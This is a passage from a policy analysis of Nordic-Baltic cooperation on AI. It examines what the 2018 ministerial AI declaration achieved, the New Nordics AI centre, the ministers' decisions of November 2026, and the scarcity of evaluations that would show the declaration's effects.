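Its AI Act network was further along than most of the other projects, but still under way. Nordic Innovation's *Establishing a Nordic AI Act Implementation Network* describes a 2025–2026 project to collect existing compliance tools and national good practice on one platform. Small companies without in-house lawyers would benefit most. Lähdemäki said that companies wanted to know what the Act meant in practice, and Guðmundsson saw a shortage of people able to audit AI systems. Neither said how many companies the network had helped.

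The leaders also planned to open an AI support hub for authorities and companies in 2026, but there is no evidence that it had opened by November. A separate project, Nordic AI Union, had nearly completed a preliminary study of a joint Nordic sandbox, and the centre planned to build on the results. Guðmundsson hoped to present a Nordic approach to responsible AI towards the end of the year, saying that explanations of the term had so far been vague. If it appears, it could be the closest thing yet to the guidelines promised in 2018, although it would come from a centre run by national AI organisations rather than from ministers.

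Cooperation on language models has its own funding. Digital Watch's *Nordic ministers fund AI language model network* reports that Nordic ministers agreed on 29 October 2025, a week after the centre's launch, to finance a network linked to it. Members share knowledge and look for ways to cooperate so that AI tools work well in smaller languages. There is no evidence that the network has trained a model. In September 2026, Nina Teigland of the Language Council of Norway was still asking what the centre should do. Her *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (2026) argues that the Nordic countries should develop their own models, because the largest technology companies regard the region as a small market and do not always share its interests.

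### The decisions of 6 November 2026

The centre was called Nordic-Baltic for a year before it had Baltic partners. *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network* (Šimonytė, 2026) reports that it formally admitted organisations from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania at a high-level forum in Copenhagen on 6 November 2026. Latvia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre had signed a three-year memorandum with New Nordics AI on 21 October, agreeing to cooperate on applying the AI Act, technology for regional languages, the use of AI in business, and digital skills. Skills and wider use by business were also aims of the 2018 declaration.

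Participants at the forum also received fourteen recommendations. Šimonytė describes four of them: making it easier for AI companies to operate across borders, making wider use of validated AI in healthcare, bringing AI into teacher education, and coordinating how countries approach EU rules on data centres. As in 2024, the recommendations were not binding on governments.

On the same day, the Nordic and Baltic digital ministers adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty that set a direction towards 2030. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026), they wrote that the region had become too reliant on a few providers of critical digital services and infrastructure. They wanted closer cooperation on buying cloud services, protecting subsea cables, research and skills, while staying open to international partners and fair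 competition. They mentioned the AI centre as an existing joint project in the region. Google and Microsoft, two of the centre's funders, are among the world's largest cloud providers, which shows how hard it may be to reduce the dependence.

Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced at the meeting that the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would be Norway's main priority when it chairs the cooperation in 2027. He spoke of understanding the risks of advanced systems and making sure developers and users handle them safely. This is a new subject for MR-DIGITAL. In 2018 the ministers mentioned the risks of AI only in general terms.

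The Norwegian government presented the priority as a continuation of a more recent initiative. In September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had called for international control of AI to keep it under human direction and oversight, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). Norway is also pursuing the subject outside the region. On 12 November, it agreed with Britain to cooperate on AI security and international governance, among other things, in the UK Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

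## How the results have been judged

No one appears to have published a formal evaluation of the 2018 declaration. There is also no sign of the evaluation of MR-DIGITAL that the Danish government expected in 2019, before the countries decided whether to keep the council. They kept it after its original mandate ended in 2020. The Nordic Council of Ministers later gave the council's period as 2017–2024, and its current programme runs to 2030. The governments may have reviewed its work internally. Ministers publicly praised their own cooperation. Jóhannsson told the Nordic Council in 2019 that the Council of Ministers had created an effective platform for working together on digitalisation.

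The Council of Ministers commissions evaluations in other fields. In 2019 its senior officials for regional policy hired ÅSUB, Åland's statistics and research institute, to examine how the countries were carrying out their regional development programme. *Utvärdering av genomförandet av Nordiskt samarbetsprogram för regional utveckling och planering 2017-2020* (2019) covers the same years as MR-DIGITAL's first mandate. ÅSUB had an adopted programme to work from, whereas anyone evaluating the AI declaration would have had to invent the targets first.

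### The secretariat's report on 2021–2024

The closest thing to an evaluation is *Mot ett hållbart och integrerat Norden* ("Towards a sustainable and integrated Nordic region"), which the Nordic Council of Ministers published in October 2025. In it, the Council's secretariat reviewed all Nordic cooperation from 2021 to 2024, from fisheries to gender equality, against twelve goals and concluded that the Council had delivered on all of them.

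That conclusion is hard to test. The secretariat was assessing its own organisation and presented only a selection of results. The prime ministers had asked for clear targets and follow-up, but the secretariat introduced its new method for describing and measuring effects only at the end of 2024, when the period was almost over, so it could mostly record what the Council had produced. On AI, for example, it listed a *Nordic Ethical AI Guidebook* with lessons from a Nordic sandbox for ethical AI, but did not report who had used the guidebook. The guidebook covers a similar subject to the ethical guidelines promised in 2018, but the secretariat placed it among reports and analyses, not among ministers' decisions.

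The secretariat was more critical of how the Council had managed its work. It found that the twelve goals were unclear and overlapped, and that most policy sectors had paid them limited attention because they followed their own cooperation programmes.

### Plans for evaluating the 2025–2030 programme

Those programmes are now the governing documents. The Nordic Council of Ministers split MR-DIGITAL's programme for 2025–2030 into two three-year work plans and required an evaluation between them, around the end of 2027. The digital ministers can then use the findings to adjust the programme and design the second work plan. They and the Secretary General can also order other evaluations. The Nordic Council of Ministers (2024) also planned to report separately on the targets for each budget item, starting in 2025, partly to give evaluators better material.

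These arrangements are a clear improvement on 2018, but evaluators will find little about AI to measure. Only one of the programme's nine subgoals names AI, and it calls for "trustworthy, secure, responsible, and sustainable use of technology". Under the Council's new method, a subgoal should describe what the Council will do, but the ministers named no activity in this one. They wrote that the region could lead by example and that MR-DIGITAL provided a platform for cooperation. The work plans may be more specific. The ministers also did not say who would carry out the mid-point evaluation. They never mentioned the 2018 declaration in the programme, so an evaluator would have no particular reason to go back to it.

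### Assessments by outsiders and advisers

Access Now, a digital rights group, seems to be the only outside organisation to have assessed the declaration itself. Its report *Mapping Regulatory Proposals for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2018) reviews AI policy in the EU and several European countries from a human rights perspective. Access Now thought it too early to judge the Nordic-Baltic plan's compliance "at such a high level of generality", and noted that the governments had proposed to develop standards without saying what they should be. It gave the ministers credit for mentioning transparency, privacy and portability, but criticised them for leaving out bias, inclusion and due process, and for treating regulation mainly as a burden on business.

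Access Now published this criticism in November 2018, when the declaration was six months old, so it concerns the text and not the results. Access Now found that most of the European strategies it examined contained much about ethics and considerably less about law, so the Nordic and Baltic ministers were not unusually vague.

In August 2018 Etzold and Opitz (2018), in *Policy Analysis*, reviewed statements from 14 national and regional governments around the Baltic Sea on how they had followed up a 2017 resolution by the region's parliamentarians. The parliamentarians' conference had commissioned the review. Most of the governments' digital measures were national, which was the situation the ministers in Stockholm wanted to change. Etzold and Opitz urged the governments to consider what "tangible measures" they could take jointly. The review's section on digitalisation does not mention the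 AI declaration, but the omission means little because the governments were answering a resolution from the year before.

The other analysis, *Good AI for Good* (Theodorou, Nieves and Dignum, 2022), suggests that the Nordic countries had not developed a distinctive approach to AI, at least in their attention to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. It compared the strategies of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden with those of Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States, and with two international sets of guidelines, by searching the texts for 131 keywords linked to the goals. Denmark's strategy touched on 15 goals, Finland's and Norway's on 11 each and Sweden's on 9, while Germany's and Japan's touched on 12 each. The paper concluded that the Nordic countries did not stand out, despite their long commitment to the goals.

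Theodorou and colleagues also cited earlier research showing that the Nordic governments understood transparency differently. Norway's understanding included citizens' access to government information, while Denmark and Finland focused more on data ethics and education. Both findings fit poorly with the idea of a common Nordic approach. But counting keywords measures how governments write their national strategies, not what they achieve together. The researchers also did not examine the 2018 declaration or the Baltic countries.

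The most direct criticism of the cooperation came from people working for the Council's own bodies. In the 2020 data study published by the Council of Ministers, consultants found that AI initiatives "remain fragmented". Nordic Innovation commissioned EY, which in 2022 was still recommending that the countries raise leaders' competence in AI and share best practice, according to Sunnanmark. Nordic Innovation also set up the expert group that found no unified Nordic approach in 2024.

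These advisers knew the cooperation well and had no obvious wish to make it look bad, so their findings deserve some weight. But they were asked to recommend joint measures, and the best argument for joint measures is that the countries are working separately. None of them set out to measure what the 2018 declaration had achieved.

### Listings without a verdict

Some international bodies mention the declaration without judging it. *Declaration on AI in the Nordic-baltic Region* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, repeats the seven points and classifies the declaration as "Active" and "Non-binding". A national contact point added the entry in July 2025, seven years after the signing. The entry lists no results, so "Active" is not evidence that anyone was still working on the declaration.

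*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the declaration with two later activities, the 2024 Copenhagen forum and the joint AI centre, under the Nordic Council of Ministers. This grouping does not show that the declaration led to the later work, because the report groups many other organisations' activities in the same way.

NordForsk, the Council of Ministers' research funding body, comes closest to crediting the declaration with any influence. In an overview written before the expert group presented its advice, it said the declaration had "already put forward" a Nordic focus on AI. It also listed later work, including legal studies of digital administration and Nordic Innovation's projects, but did not trace any of it to the declaration or assess the declaration's effects.

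NordForsk reported on the results of public-sector digitalisation research projects it had funded. The researchers themselves said that working across borders had improved the scientific quality of their work. This is evidence about a separately funded research programme, not the declaration.

### A statement of intent or an agenda

None of these researchers and organisations calls the declaration "aspirational". The Swedish government comes closest by calling it a "declaration of intent", but that phrase describes the kind of document the ministers signed, not its results. The view that the declaration was mostly a statement of intent is therefore an inference from the evidence.

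The missing budget and deadlines are not the only support for that view. The same group of governments had been more specific a year earlier. Chaffey (2017), then a state secretary in the Norwegian government, noted that the April 2017 declaration was much more concrete than what often comes out of international meetings. Money was also available for digital cooperation. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *More efficient co-operation on digitalisation*, the Council had set aside one million Danish kroner for 2017 to prepare a project on the digital single market, and had secured funds to continue until 2020. The 2018 declaration assigned none of this money to AI, and was followed mainly by two studies and a hackathon.

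The opposing view is that this standard is wrong, because ministers use short declarations to agree on which subjects deserve attention and leave money and projects to later decisions. Eriksson presented the 2018 declaration this way when the Government of Sweden announced that Sweden would lead the cooperation "into the next stage". Two years later the consultants cited the declaration in their study, and Nordic Innovation cited both the declaration and the study when it presented a four-year programme.

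The declaration may even have influenced the joint AI centre, by way of the programme, one agency and some of the same staff. Sunnanmark described responsible use of data and ethical AI as the programme's starting point, and ethical AI then became the expert group's subject. The 2022 presentation also names Olivia Rekman, who two years later spoke publicly for the group's proposal for a centre.

The Council's own vision for 2030 is an example of successful agenda-setting. The Nordic prime ministers adopted it in August 2019, and Nordic Innovation's programme was later meant to support it. The secretariat reported in 2025 that staff across the organisation referred to the vision in steering documents and project descriptions. The Council had also moved money between policy sectors to strengthen the vision's green priority. Comparing the declaration with the vision is somewhat unfair, because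 prime ministers have more authority than digital ministers and the vision covers all Nordic cooperation.

Still, there is little sign that the AI declaration had a similar effect on MR-DIGITAL, the council whose ministers signed it. Five months after the signing, Berner told the Nordic Council that MR-DIGITAL's work was based on the 2017 declaration. The Nordic Council of Ministers also names the 2017 and 2020 declarations as the basis for the cooperation. If the AI declaration set an agenda, it did so mainly at Nordic Innovation, which answers to the business ministers.

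### Testing attribution

Three questions help to separate results of the declaration from work that merely came after it:

- Does a later document cite the declaration?
- Was the work already under way in May 2018?
- Would another cause explain it?

A citation of the declaration is weak evidence of its influence, since officials often refer to earlier declarations to show that a project has political support. The declaration may also have influenced work that does not cite it, because people can take up an idea without recording where it came from.

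The data projects are the most likely results of the declaration. The 2020 study and Nordic Innovation's programme both cite it, and neither the study nor the hackathon had begun in 2018. Nordic Smart Government, however, is older than the declaration. The newer work may also have had other causes. The business ministers approved their own AI working group the day after the signing, and EU law soon required governments to open valuable datasets. Either could have led to a similar study. The declaration probably helped to justify the data projects and may have shaped them. Showing that they depended on it would take stronger evidence, such as a funding decision in which ministers gave the declaration as their reason, and no such document has come to light.

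The case that the declaration led to New Nordics AI is much weaker. The centre was not under way in 2018, so the declaration could in principle have inspired it, but the published accounts point instead to the 2024 expert group and the pace of AI development. Leveaux, whose employer funds the centre, also told GRIP that no country or organisation could build the necessary capacity alone. Ministers at the Copenhagen forum strongly supported closer cooperation, and NordForsk noted that members of the Nordic Council were debating a Nordic centre for AI knowledge while the expert group was still working. Accounts of a new project might well omit a six-year-old declaration, and the connection through Nordic Innovation's staff remains possible, but the declaration was at most a distant influence.

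Digital identity was already on the ministers' agenda in April 2017, when they agreed to develop digital services that work across borders. Norway's digitalisation agency, Digdir, led the NOBID project on using electronic IDs in neighbouring countries until it ended in 2020 (Digdir 2021). Work under the same name continued in the Council's programme for cross-border digital services, and by the end of 2024 this work had produced a roadmap and an analysis of how to match a person's identity between national population registers. EU rules on electronic identification gave the governments another reason to continue. There is no evidence that the AI declaration contributed to this work.

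In its 2025 report, the secretariat of the Nordic Council of Ministers noted that Nordic projects had followed up ministers' declarations on identity matching. It also described a tool for monitoring the spread of 5G networks as part of the follow-up to the prime ministers' 5G declaration, which dates from the same month as the AI declaration. But it did not credit the AI declaration with anything in the chapters on innovation, skills and Nordic integration, where the digital projects appear.
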